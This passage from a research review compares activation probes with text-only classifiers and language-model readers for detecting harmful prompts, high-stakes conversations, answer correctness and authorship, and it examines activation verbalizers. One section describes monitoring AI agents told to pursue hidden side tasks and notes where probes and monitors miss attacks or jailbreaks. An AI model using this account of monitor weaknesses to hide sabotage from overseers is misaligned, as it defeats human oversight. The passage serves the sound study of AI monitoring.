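The second probe had clearly stopped using format, but it is less certain what it used instead. Both deployment sets came from ShareGPT, a collection of user messages, and the evaluation sets came from four benchmarks, so a probe could do well by recognizing typical ShareGPT subject matter. The opening line of a MuTual dialogue also contains little to show that it comes from a test, and Devbunova calls the line a proxy. The study controls for text by rewriting prompts but doesn't train a text-only classifier, which could show whether the remaining signal is obvious from the words.

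The finding may not apply to Nguyen and colleagues' probe, which they built from different training pairs on a much larger model. But it shows that length is a poor control here, because Devbunova's first probe would have easily passed a length control even though it tracked little except format.

### Gains over word counts that survived

Some probes have clearly outperformed word-level baselines. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied the steps that models write out while solving math problems. They had GPT-5 divide this reasoning into short spans and label each with one of eight operations, such as extracting a fact from the problem, recalling a formula, doing arithmetic, or splitting the problem into smaller ones (decomposition). They then trained probes to identify each span's operation from the model's activations.

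The baselines were two text classifiers, which were logistic regressions on word counts and on TF-IDF trained on the same spans, and a third classifier that used only how far through the reasoning a span occurred. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the eight operations, using the better of the two text classifiers.

| Model | Position only | Words only | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
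| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.708 | 0.854 | 0.895 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

The probe's lead over the text classifier ranges from 0.041 to 0.097. The exception is decomposition, an operation that models tend to mark with stock phrases. There, the text classifier did slightly better than the probe by area under the precision-recall curve, which penalizes false alarms more heavily than AUROC does when positive cases are rare.

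Jeong and colleagues also tested the probes on spans whose text could mislead them. On spans containing vocabulary typical of a different operation, the probes still averaged 0.919 for Qwen3-8B and 0.884 for Qwen2.5-7B. On spans where digits and mathematical symbols made up between half and three quarters of the tokens, the average over five operations was 0.917. Arithmetic was lowest at 0.816, as expected if a high density of digits normally helps to identify it. These results make it unlikely that the probes only detect keywords.

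The text classifiers, though, saw only the words inside the span, while the activations also carry information from everything before it. When the researchers stopped the first token of a span from attending to the previous 30 tokens, its activation matched the labeled operation less well. Some of the probe's lead may therefore come from text that the baseline never received. Giving the classifier the preceding sentences too would make the comparison fairer.

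The labels also limit what the experiment can show. GPT-5 assigned them by reading the text, so a good enough reader could recover them without activations. They were imperfect too, matching the majority view of human annotators on 64 of 84 sampled spans. The experiment shows a gain in usable information, meaning that a linear classifier can extract the operation more easily from the model's activations than from word counts. It doesn't reveal an operation hidden from someone reading the reasoning.

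The other surviving gain also concerns harmful prompts. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models (models before chat training) using XSTest, and tested them on kinds of prompt not seen in training, together with the harmful prompts containing the same alarming words. The probes reached AUROCs between 0.878 and 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text classifier, which used short character sequences. The probe won all 32 comparisons (eight held-out groups of prompts for each of the four models).

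This looks very different from Wang and colleagues' result on XSTest, where probes flagged up to 80% of the safe prompts. Much of the difference probably comes from training data. Wang and colleagues trained their probes on datasets in which alarming words and certain phrasings nearly always indicated harm. Tsatsos used training prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share those words, so probes could do well only by using some other cue. Devbunova's paired training similarly made format less useful as a cue.

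The probes' advantage was smaller on other prompts. Tsatsos tested the same probes on OR-Bench, which has 1,319 benign requests that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. The probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840 and the text classifier 0.640, so the lead ranged from 0.20 for the largest model down to 0.03 for Llama-3.1-8B, where the confidence intervals overlapped. At their default cutoff, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic requests, 29% to 42% of the benign ones that sounded harmful, and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. The probes had learned more than vocabulary, but they were still partly detecting whether a request sounded harmful.

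Cutoffs transferred worse than rankings. A cutoff that caught 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts. The same kind of failure makes fixed-cutoff accuracy hard to interpret in Wang and colleagues' tests. Anyone using such a probe would have to reset the cutoff for each new source of prompts.

Tsatsos mainly tested whether a probe still works after developers train the model further. He applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model, a chat version and a version trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. On XSTest, AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, even though the direction separating safe from unsafe prompts rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. The reasoning training rotated directions built from labels unrelated to safety by similar amounts, so the rotation isn't evidence that this training specifically changed how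 the model represents harm.

The baseline in this study, a character classifier, was stronger than one based on prompt length or single words, but still fairly weak. It had to learn everything from about 400 prompts, whereas the probe could use what the model had learned from its much larger training corpus. A language model reading the prompts would have had the same advantage as the probe.

### Language models as readers

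McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared probes with classifiers that read only the text. The task was to detect conversations, such as requests for medical advice, in which a model's response could have serious real-world consequences. They trained the probes on activations from Llama-3.3-70B using about 8,000 synthetic examples, then tested them on six datasets from other sources, including medical notes, tool-use requests and mental-health posts.

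Their best-performing probes combine information from every token. The attention probe, for instance, learns one direction that scores how high-stakes each token looks and another that sets how much weight the token gets. A probe that used only the last token consistently did badly, probably because the stakes often depend on details spread throughout a conversation.

The probe scored far higher than TF-IDF on the six test datasets, but that comparison needs some care. The researchers had used a word-count classifier to filter the training data, removing examples in which words such as "minor" or "trivial" revealed the label. This was good practice because it discouraged the probe from learning keywords, but it also left a TF-IDF classifier with less to learn from. The probe was still sensitive to some words. It flagged a question about leaving through an "emergency exit" to collect a food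 delivery, but not after the researchers deleted "emergency".

The stronger baselines were language models that read the conversation. Some were only prompted, with the best of four prompts chosen for each, and others were fine-tuned on the same synthetic data as the probe. The probe beat every 1-billion-parameter model and a fine-tuned Gemma-3-12B. A fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and the largest prompted models did better than the probe.

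The most informative of these text-only classifiers is a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, because it has the same knowledge as the model that produced the activations. The probe's average AUROC was 0.916. The paper gives the prompted model's average as 0.929 in one appendix and 0.970 in another, so the probe trailed by 0.013 to 0.054. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same discrepancy affects which method won, because the probe scored 0.887 and the prompted model scored either 0.877 or 0.916.

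AUROC also hides a practical difference. When both methods could wrongly flag only 1% of low-stakes conversations, the probe caught 43% of the high-stakes ones and the best reader caught 55%. The probe overtook the prompted 70-billion-parameter model when McKenzie and colleagues gave the probe extra training examples from the test sources. They didn't give the fine-tuned readers those examples, so the result shows that a little data from the test sources helps probes a lot, but not that it helps probes more than readers.

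Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* reports a similar comparison for requests to help with cyberattacks. The probes used activations from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the text-only classifiers were three Gemini models given a fixed prompt. The nine test datasets included attacks buried in prompts of up to a million tokens and attacks rewritten as stories. The team combined the errors into one score, in which flagging ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as missing an attack.

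| Classifier | Ordinary requests flagged | Long-prompt attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading | 0.3% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading | 0.2% | 13.4% | 33.9% | 2.21% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reading | 0.7% | 55.4% | 41.8% | 3.71% |
| Averaging linear probe | 1.1% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.18% |

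The linear probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt because it averages its scores over all tokens, and a short harmful request barely changes the average across hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens. The selected probe instead computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest one. That change brought it close to the two larger readers, although it was never trained on long prompts. A weak probe can mislead just as a weak baseline can, since anyone who tried only the linear probe would have concluded that reading the text was far better.

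In the results table, one probe has a weighted error of 2.50%, worse than both Flash and Pro, although the paper's text says it beat all the language models. The best probe, at 2.38%, was trained on long prompts, which raised the training cost 22-fold. The scoring also slightly favored the probes, because the team chose each probe's cutoff to minimize weighted error on separate validation data and picked the best of 100 training runs, while the language models gave plain yes-or-no decisions. A poor prompt didn't obviously hold the language models back, since eight alternatives brought no significant improvement.

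Probes have most recently outperformed text-only classifiers at monitoring for deception and sabotage. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier comparisons as mixed, and cites Parrack and colleagues (2025) among the work in which probes did at least as well as monitors without access to activations. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues trained probes on 163,016 transcripts labeled for whether the model says something it believes to be false. They then used the probes to monitor AI agents, some of which were told to pursue a hidden side task while doing ordinary work.

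After each of the agent's actions, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They measured the probe's score with the answer "Yes" filled in and again with "No", and used the difference to judge the action. The text-only classifiers were given the transcript up to the same point and rated its suspiciousness from 0 to 100. On the SHADE-Arena benchmark, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 and the best text-only classifier reached 0.977. On the BashArena benchmark, the scores were 0.980 and 0.976.

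In these results, the probes did beat capable text-only classifiers, but by small margins, and the classifiers were not given the agent's private reasoning, where an agent may state its plan openly. Hollinsworth and colleagues withheld the reasoning because they expect it to become less reliable as evidence in future models. In one of their main comparisons, they also left out commercial models such as Claude Opus 5.5 because these blocked too many of the requests.

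The readers didn't see the agent's system prompt either. If that prompt contained the side-task instruction and was still in context when the researchers collected the activations, the probe had indirect access to text that the readers lacked. The scoring partly guards against this by counting an agent's steps before it starts the side task as innocent, so detecting the instruction wouldn't be enough to score well. The wording of the inserted question could also matter. On BashArena, it asked about "a hidden side task" because less specific questions caused false alarms in long episodes. With a gap of 0.004, choices like that could decide which method scores higher.

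### Why a tie can be enough

A probe that only matches a text-only classifier can still be the better monitor because it takes so little compute to run. McKenzie and colleagues report that their attention probe adds about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token when the target model is already processing the conversation. Llama-3.3-70B uses about 140 billion to read the same token, roughly 8.5 million times as many.

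The saving makes it practical to check every conversation with the probe and send only some to a reader. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations are high-stakes. A probe that catches 43% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would pass on 430 real cases and 9,990 false alarms, about 1% of the traffic. The other 570 high-stakes conversations would never reach the reader. A developer could lower the probe's cutoff to catch more of them, but the reader would then have more to process. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that wrongly flagging 20% to 40% of low-stakes conversations could be acceptable when the only consequence is a second check.

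Both monitoring studies also tested sending the reader only the cases where the probe was least certain. McKenzie and colleagues sent it the conversations with probe scores nearest the median, then averaged the probe's and reader's scores. With a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B as the reader, sending 40% of the conversations worked about as well as sending all of them. Several combinations did better than either method alone, even when the reader was weaker than the probe. The exceptions were the prompted 70-billion-parameter model, which did no better with the probe than alone, and a prompted 1-billion-parameter model, which made the results much worse.

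The Gemini team used the probe's classification when its score was very high or very low and sent the remaining 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide and overlapped. Combining the two methods can help because they make different mistakes. The selected probe missed 2.4% of attacks that used published jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 8.7% for Flash, but it missed twice as many of the attacks rewritten as stories as Flash did. These results informed Google's decision to use probes in Gemini products.

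The case for deploying probes is weaker in some settings. Someone who can use a model only through a company's interface can't read its activations. A word-count classifier also takes little compute, so a probe has to be more accurate to justify using it instead, ideally on prompts from a source that neither was trained on. An attacker can also look for inputs that fool the probe. In the Gemini study, none of the probes or text classifiers withstood all of the published jailbreaks.

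## Do hidden states reveal more about a model than outside evidence does?

Most labels in the last section were facts about the text, which a good enough reader could work out without the target model. Whether a model will answer a question correctly also depends on the model, so its hidden states are a natural place to look. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025), Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states of models that reason in writing, at points where the reasoning had reached an intermediate answer. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the probes separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.82 and 0.84 on two sets of math problems and 0.67 on logic puzzles. Stopping the reasoning once the probe assigned a high enough probability that the answer was correct reduced token use by up to 24% without lowering accuracy. In *No Answer Needed* (2025),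 Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues found a signal of correctness after the model had read the question but before it had written anything.

These results show that hidden states predict success. Whether the hidden states contain privileged information depends on how well the probes predict success compared with the model's outputs and with other models given the same question.

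### Confidence as a baseline

There are several ways to measure a model's confidence from its outputs. The simplest is token probability, usually the average log-probability that the model gave to the tokens of its answer. Another is entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many next tokens. Neither requires running the model again, but both also reflect wording, since a model can split its probability among several phrasings of the same fact. P(True) avoids this by prompting the model to say whether a given answer is correct and taking the probability of "yes".

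Researchers measure agreement by sampling several answers to a question and counting how many match. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) estimates that this takes roughly ten times more inference, and notes that agreement gives a score for the question rather than for any particular answer. Stated confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is.

A probe's lead can depend heavily on which output-only baseline it is compared with. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), Gemma 3 4B stated the highest possible confidence on 97.7% of questions but answered only 57.2% correctly. AUROC was 0.554 for stated confidence, 0.701 for entropy and 0.805 for a probe, so the probe led stated confidence by 0.251 but entropy by only 0.104. The paper also reports 0.999 for agreement among ten samples, but that figure seems to be based on the number of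 correct samples, which requires the answer key, instead of the number of matching ones.

### Probes against the model's own confidence

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) compared probes with three output baselines on four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each model saw a medical exam question with a proposed answer, and the label was whether that answer was correct. The probe's AUROC was 0.06 to 0.11 higher than that of agreement and 0.13 to 0.31 higher than that of entropy. Both of these baselines measure the model's certainty, which is weak evidence about whether the proposed answer is correct, because a model replying yes or no can be as certain when it rejects a wrong answer as when it accepts a right one.

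P(True) is a fairer test because it separates "yes" from "no". The probe beat it by 0.05 and 0.04 on the two smaller models, but by no more than 0.01 on the two larger ones. Even the leads on the smaller models may be slightly inflated, because Mishra and colleagues chose the probe's best layer using the same 200 items they scored it on.

Probes had larger leads in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026). Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b wrote programs, then judged in one word whether each program was correct. The judgments had a balanced accuracy of only 57% to 74%, so it would be useful to know which ones to trust. The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether a judgment was right, using either a linear probe or the probability that the model assigned to its own judgment.

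| Test programs | Qwen, confidence | Qwen, probe | gpt-oss, confidence | gpt-oss, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same programming language as in training | 0.644 | 0.761 | 0.542 | 0.774 |
| Different programming language | 0.643 | 0.668 | 0.536 | 0.668 |
| Library tasks, after training on contest problems | 0.552 | 0.480 | 0.598 | 0.478 |
| Contest problems, after training on library tasks | 0.669 | 0.516 | 0.544 | 0.476 |

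When the programming language stayed the same, the probes did much better than the models' confidence. The confidence of gpt-oss was close to chance, possibly because Campos and colleagues made it answer without its usual reasoning. Changing the language cut the Qwen probe's lead over confidence to 0.025. When the benchmark changed, both probes fell to about chance and did worse than confidence, which needs no labeled training examples and so is less tied to a particular benchmark. Another probe used only six directions in the hidden state, chosen because swapping them between two inputs also swaps the model's verdict. It did better for Qwen when the language changed, scoring 0.728, but had no consistent advantage on gpt-oss or across benchmarks.

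Much of the probes' signal came from differences in how hard the problems were to judge. After a change of language, when Campos and colleagues compared only programs written for the same problem, the Qwen probe's AUROC was about 0.62 and the gpt-oss probe's was 0.65.

### Grammaticality and authorship

Outputs can also be a poor guide to properties other than correctness. A sentence's probability depends on how common its words and meaning are as well as on its grammar. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* trained a probe on 50,000 ordinary English sentences and copies damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. On three English grammar benchmarks, the probe separated good sentences from bad ones better than average log-probability did. It also worked in languages it had not been trained on. For Gemma-2-9B, the probe's AUROC was 0.83 in Swedish, 0.70 in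 Italian and 0.65 in Russian, compared with 0.66, 0.56 and 0.47 for probability.

Probability was more accurate than the probe on pairs of Dutch sentences with only small differences, identifying the grammatical one 86% of the time versus 84% for the same model. It was also better for judging plausibility, where both sentences are grammatical but one describes something unlikely. The probe's weaker result on plausibility supports the claim that it detects grammar, because a probe that only tracked probability should have done well there too. The comparison is still uneven, since the probe had labeled training data and probability did not. It also leaves open whether a text classifier trained on the same damaged sentences would match the probe.

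Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found a much wider gap between hidden states and outputs. Six base models and their post-trained versions judged whether short German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries came from a person or an AI. Laubrock scores each method by d′, which converts directly to AUROC. Probes reached a median AUROC of about 0.83 on the chats, 0.97 on the news and above 0.99 on the textbook summaries. The models' answers, scored by the relative probability of "AI" and "human", were often near chance or below it. Post-trained Gemma 3 12B scored about 0.28 on the chats, so it usually rated the human messages as more likely to be AI than the AI messages.

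Laubrock also ran four text baselines, using word sequences, character sequences, 14 surface statistics such as sentence length, and the average of the input embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for each token before any processing. Word sequences reached 0.89 on the chats and at least 0.99 on the other texts, and the input embeddings reached 0.85 on the chats. The models had failed to use cues that a word counter could find, so the probes seem to have uncovered unexpressed knowledge when they are compared with the models' answers alone.

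The cues were also specific to each kind of text. Probes trained on the news and applied to the chats ranked them worse than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.37 for the Gemma models. Putting 16 labeled examples in the prompt recovered some of the missing performance, and the answers on the chats improved reliably in 8 of 11 tests.

### Other models as predictors

An outside model can't see the target's hidden states, but it can read the question and perhaps the answer. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict which questions they and each other would answer correctly on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark. When the predictors could see the answer, Qwen did better than Llama even at predicting Llama's correctness. Qwen gets more MMLU questions right (83.5% versus 78.3%), so it was probably better at checking the answers.

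Removing the response took away most of that advantage. Llama then predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness.

That tie is weaker evidence than it looks. Llama answers about 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting "correct" would be about as accurate as either model. If neither model had learned much from the questions, their accuracies would match whether or not Llama had private information. AUROC would be more informative. But Xiao and colleagues found similar patterns without fine-tuning and with other model families, so the conclusion doesn't depend only on this comparison.

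Their more practical result is that a model's track record can be better evidence of whether its answer is correct than its own confidence. They trained Qwen3-8B on the graded answers of eight models, giving it the question, the response and the name of the model. It predicted Llama-3.1-8B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.807 for Llama's own P(True). For Gemma-3-27B, the scores were 0.865 and 0.707. The trained Qwen3-8B also beat predictors trained on one target at a time, by 0.041 on average. A correctness probe that beats the model's own confidence might still not beat this strong transcript-only baseline.

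Studies of whether models can predict or explain their own behavior have had mixed results. As *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Binder and colleagues found that models fine-tuned to predict their own behavior did so better than other models fine-tuned to predict that same behavior. Song and colleagues replied that models generally predict similar models better, and a model is most similar to itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that a model's explanations of its answers help predict its behavior more than explanations by models from other families that gave the same answer. Similarity could explain this too, because the explanations used for comparison always came from a different family. In the tests examined by *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a linear probe on input embeddings performed as well as the model itself.

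### Probing the target and its peers

Ashuach and colleagues tested whether a model's own hidden states predict its correctness better than other models' hidden states do. They had Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B answer questions from three factual datasets (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two math datasets (MATH and GSM1K). For each target model, they compared a self-probe on its own hidden states with cross-model probes and a probe on an embedding model of similar size. Each probe predicted from the question alone whether the target would answer correctly.

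On the full test sets, the self-probes had almost no advantage. In math, the cross-model and embedding-model probes matched them. On facts, the self-probes did slightly better than the embedding-model probe, but Qwen's and Llama's did no better than the best cross-model probe, and Gemma's beat it by about 0.02. Gemma's hidden states were also usually the best for predicting the other models' correctness, so its lead may come from representing questions better in general.

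These ties could still hide private information, because the models agreed on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of math questions, meaning that both were right or both were wrong. Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions with these results:

| | Other model right | Other model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Target right | 500 | 100 |
| Target wrong | 100 | 300 |

Now suppose that a probe on the other model's hidden states perfectly predicts whether that model will be right, but contains no separate information about the target. It predicts the target's result correctly on 800 questions, with an AUROC of about 0.79. A self-probe that uses private information and is right 80% of the time would only match that accuracy. But on the 200 questions where the models disagree, the cross-model probe is always wrong, while the self-probe gets 160 right if its errors are spread evenly.

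Ashuach and colleagues therefore trained the probes on all the questions but tested them only on those where the two models disagreed. Training only on these questions would have let a probe succeed by detecting the other model's result and reversing it. The self-probes did better on factual questions for all nine combinations of model and dataset, but they had no advantage in math.

The factual advantage of "about 5%" is the share of the remaining gap to a perfect score that the self-probe closes, so moving from an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.525 counts as 5%. In an extended version that added probes on the larger Qwen-3-32B, the three original models gained between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC, averaged over layers, and seven of the nine gains were statistically significant. The AUROC gains and the percentages together imply that the self-probes scored only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions. At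 the best layer the gains were larger, up to 0.081.

### Problems with selecting disagreements

Testing only on disagreements, like testing only on a baseline's errors, leaves out the questions where the probe does worse. In the worked example, the self-probe gets 160 more of the 200 disagreements right than the cross-model probe, but it gets 160 fewer of the other 800 questions right.

A self-probe could also win on disagreements without any private information. If the other model's hidden states contain a signal of that model's own success, the signal helps a cross-model probe on most questions but misleads it whenever the models disagree. A self-probe that responded only to general difficulty could then win because no such signal misled it. This explanation fits five of the nine factual comparisons, where the best cross-model probe scored above 0.7 on the full sets but about 0.50 or slightly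 less on disagreements. Some model's hidden states would still have to contain information about its own success, but that model need not be the target.

Ashuach and colleagues consider a different objection, that the selected questions are harder. They answer that difficulty should hurt all probes equally, but the cross-model probes were hurt more. This answer doesn't address the misleading signal, which would hurt only the cross-model probes.

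Their other results are more persuasive. The same selection produced no advantage in math, where the models disagreed more often. Any model can detect a math problem's difficulty from its text, but models differ in which facts they have learned. On facts, the advantage was near zero in early layers and grew in later ones, as one would expect if the signal came from recalling facts. The simplest interpretation is that the hidden states of each of the three models contain a little information about which facts that model can recall.

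Much of the factual signal is still just familiarity with the topic. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns, the probes kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance on the factual datasets.

A cleaner test would avoid selection altogether by applying conditional probing to all the questions, with the other model's hidden states as the baseline.

### Two answers to the same question

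Another way to rule out difficulty is to compare a model's correct and incorrect answers to the same question. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, did this with Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs each token through the same 48 layers four times. Kirin sampled four responses to each of a set of synthetic logic questions, then trained a probe to predict whether the final answer would be correct. The probe used the hidden states over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, and Kirin kept only responses that had not stated a conclusion by then.

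| Predictor | AUROC across questions |
|---|---|
| Token confidence | 0.515 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, reading the text | 0.552 |
| TF-IDF on the text | 0.641 |
| Proof depth and prompt length | 0.686 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.758 |
| Fine-tuned DeBERTa, reading the text | 0.770 |

The probe clearly beat TF-IDF, but not DeBERTa, another language model. The two fine-tuned readers' scores differed by more than 0.2, so the comparison depended heavily on the choice of reader. DeBERTa's result also depended on how responses were labeled. Some responses gave more than one final answer, and when Kirin labeled them by the first one instead of the last, DeBERTa fell to 0.523 while the probe scored 0.777.

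Difficulty explained much of the probe's success across questions. On a second set of 1,164 harder questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.683. A baseline that used token confidence and six simple facts about each question, such as its length and the number of rules, had an AUROC of 0.681. Adding the probe to this baseline raised the AUROC by 0.053, to 0.734, but the confidence interval for the improvement just included zero.

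On the same set, Kirin then compared pairs of answers to a single question, one correct and one incorrect. The probe gave the correct answer the higher score in 74% of 73 held-out pairs, compared with 52% for token confidence and the facts about the question. Neither the question's difficulty nor another model's success on it can explain this result, because both are the same for the two answers.

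However, the visible text could explain it. TF-IDF on the same 48 tokens picked the correct answer in 75% of the pairs, and DeBERTa in 72%. The signal seems to have come largely from wrong answers that the model reached too quickly. Across all 237 pairs from the second set, the probe was right 76% of the time when the wrong answer came first and 52% when it didn't. On the first set, the probe beat DeBERTa within questions by about 0.10, but Kirin ran that analysis after seeing the main results. The within-question signal wasn't distinguishable from chance on grade-school math problems (53%) or in another version of the model (57%).

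Kirin also tested whether the probe could help decide which answers to withhold. When several finished answers to the same question were available, the probe added nothing measurable to a baseline that included how well those answers agreed.

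## Do descriptions of activations say more than the input text?

A probe detects only what a researcher chose in advance, whereas an activation verbalizer produces sentences and so could reveal things nobody thought to look for. Its output is also harder to trace to a source, because a verbalizer is itself a language model. The output may describe something the target model computed, but the verbalizer may also recover the input text from the activations and respond to that, or use what it learned in its own training.

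Verbalizers sometimes report information that isn't in the input text. The clearest cases involve models whose weights researchers have altered. For ordinary questions about a text, a capable language model that reads the text has usually done at least as well as a verbalizer.

### How verbalizers work

Patchscopes and SelfIE both copy an activation, usually the last token's, from the target model and use it to replace an activation in a verbalizer model running on a different prompt. The verbalizer then continues its prompt using the copied activation. Neither method needs training if the verbalizer is a copy of the target.

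Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) inserts one layer's activations for every token in the text into the verbalizer and fine-tunes it to answer questions about them. The training questions have known answers, such as the tone a system prompt specified for the assistant.

Activation oracles extend this approach with more varied training. Karvonen and colleagues used about 1 million examples, which included questions about system prompts, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the activations. The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder token for each activation. At each placeholder, they add the target's activation v to the oracle's own activation h, after scaling v to the same length as h:

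h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) don't need questions with known answers. Instead, training rewards the verbalizer and the second network, called the reconstructor, when the activation ĥ rebuilt from the description is close to the original h. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as the fraction of variance explained, where h̄ is the average activation:

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

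A reconstructor that always outputs the average activation scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. This objective doesn't require readable English, so both networks first trained on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text up to each activation, which brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. The main training penalized the verbalizer for drifting too far from its earlier writing, and the score rose to between 0.6 and 0.8.

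Both oracles and NLAs are trained on something close to text inversion. An NLA starts out as a summarizer of the text. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) reports that an oracle has to predict neighboring tokens in about 600,000 of its training examples.

### Answering from the text instead

Li and colleagues tested Patchscopes and LIT on a benchmark that earlier work had used to promote both methods. The target model reads a text that mentions, for example, a country or an athlete, and the verbalizer must name the country's currency or the athlete's sport. Their baseline gave the same language model the text and the question, but no activations. The table gives average accuracy over six kinds of fact.

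| Model | Text reader | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

Although LIT and the text reader tied overall on Llama, their accuracy differed for some kinds of fact. LIT was significantly better at naming an athlete's sport (0.84 versus 0.76) and playing position (0.66 versus 0.59), but worse at naming the country a food comes from (0.45 versus 0.58). Patchscopes did worse than the text reader even though Li and colleagues gave it one attempt for each layer of the verbalizer and counted it as correct if any attempt contained the answer. With only one attempt from one layer, its accuracy on Llama was no higher than 0.22 for any kind of fact.

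They then checked whether the activations preserved enough of the text for a verbalizer to answer from it. They trained a separate copy of Llama to reconstruct text from layer-15 activations, using 8.8 million passages from MS MARCO, a collection of web text. They used it to reconstruct the benchmark's texts from their activations and gave the reconstructions to an ordinary Llama that saw no activations. That Llama averaged 0.64, the same as both LIT and a reader of the original text. Reconstructions from only one token's activation were much less accurate, and the best reader of them averaged about 0.3.

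The inversion experiment shows that a verbalizer could get LIT's score through text inversion alone. LIT may not work this way, since a verbalizer that read the target's knowledge directly could get the same score. To distinguish between these two mechanisms, researchers need facts that the target has learned but that neither the text nor the verbalizer can supply.

### Whose knowledge is the verbalizer reporting?

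Li and colleagues created such facts with PersonaQA, a set of biographies of and interviews with fictional people. They fine-tuned target models on these texts, gave each target a text that named a person, and asked the verbalizer for six attributes, such as the person's country of origin and favorite food. In the original version, the attributes fit what the name suggests about the person's background. A shuffled version breaks that connection, and a fantasy version uses invented names and attributes. The table gives average accuracy on Llama.

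| Version | Text reader | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

LIT named the right country 72% of the time on the original version but only 3% of the time on the shuffled version. When Li and colleagues gave the verbalizer activations from a target trained on shuffled facts, its answers matched the original facts better than the ones the target had learned, so it was evidently guessing from the names. Without the shuffled version, the 72% would have looked like strong evidence that LIT was reading the target's knowledge. Li and colleagues attribute the remaining success of Patchscopes to luck, because there are few common sports and board games and the method gets many attempts.

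They next varied which of the two models knew the fantasy facts.

| Target knows the facts | Verbalizer knows the facts | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| No | Yes | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Both verbalizers scored slightly higher when the target lacked the facts than when it had them. If they had been reporting facts stored in the target, they would have scored zero when it had none. The activations seem to have conveyed the name, and the verbalizer seems to have supplied the rest. Guessing may also account for part of these scores, because Li and colleagues reduced the possible answers to ten or fewer per attribute after the test in the top row.

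The zeros in the top row are less informative than they look, because a verbalizer could score only by producing invented words it had never seen. It's also unclear how well the activations represented the facts. In the version with fewer answers, a linear probe on the target's activations averaged only 0.25.

Li and colleagues note that their models were small, at about 8 billion parameters, and that their scoring rule penalized wordy answers. They counted an answer only if it appeared within the first 20 tokens, and text readers tended to produce wordy responses, while LIT had been trained to produce brief ones. That may explain some of LIT's lead over the text reader on the original version of PersonaQA. If so, the text reader's tie with LIT on the earlier benchmark would also understate how well reading the text works.

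Karvonen and colleagues tested activation oracles on their own shuffled version of PersonaQA. They trained each oracle on an ordinary model's activations, then applied it to a copy of that model fine-tuned on the dataset's fictional people. The copy was given only "My name is" and a name. For open models, accuracy rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with it, and it reached 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. Often only three to five of the 100 people shared a given attribute, so guessing would usually score 5% or less. Neither the text nor the oracle's knowledge contained the answers, so this gain must have come from the activations.

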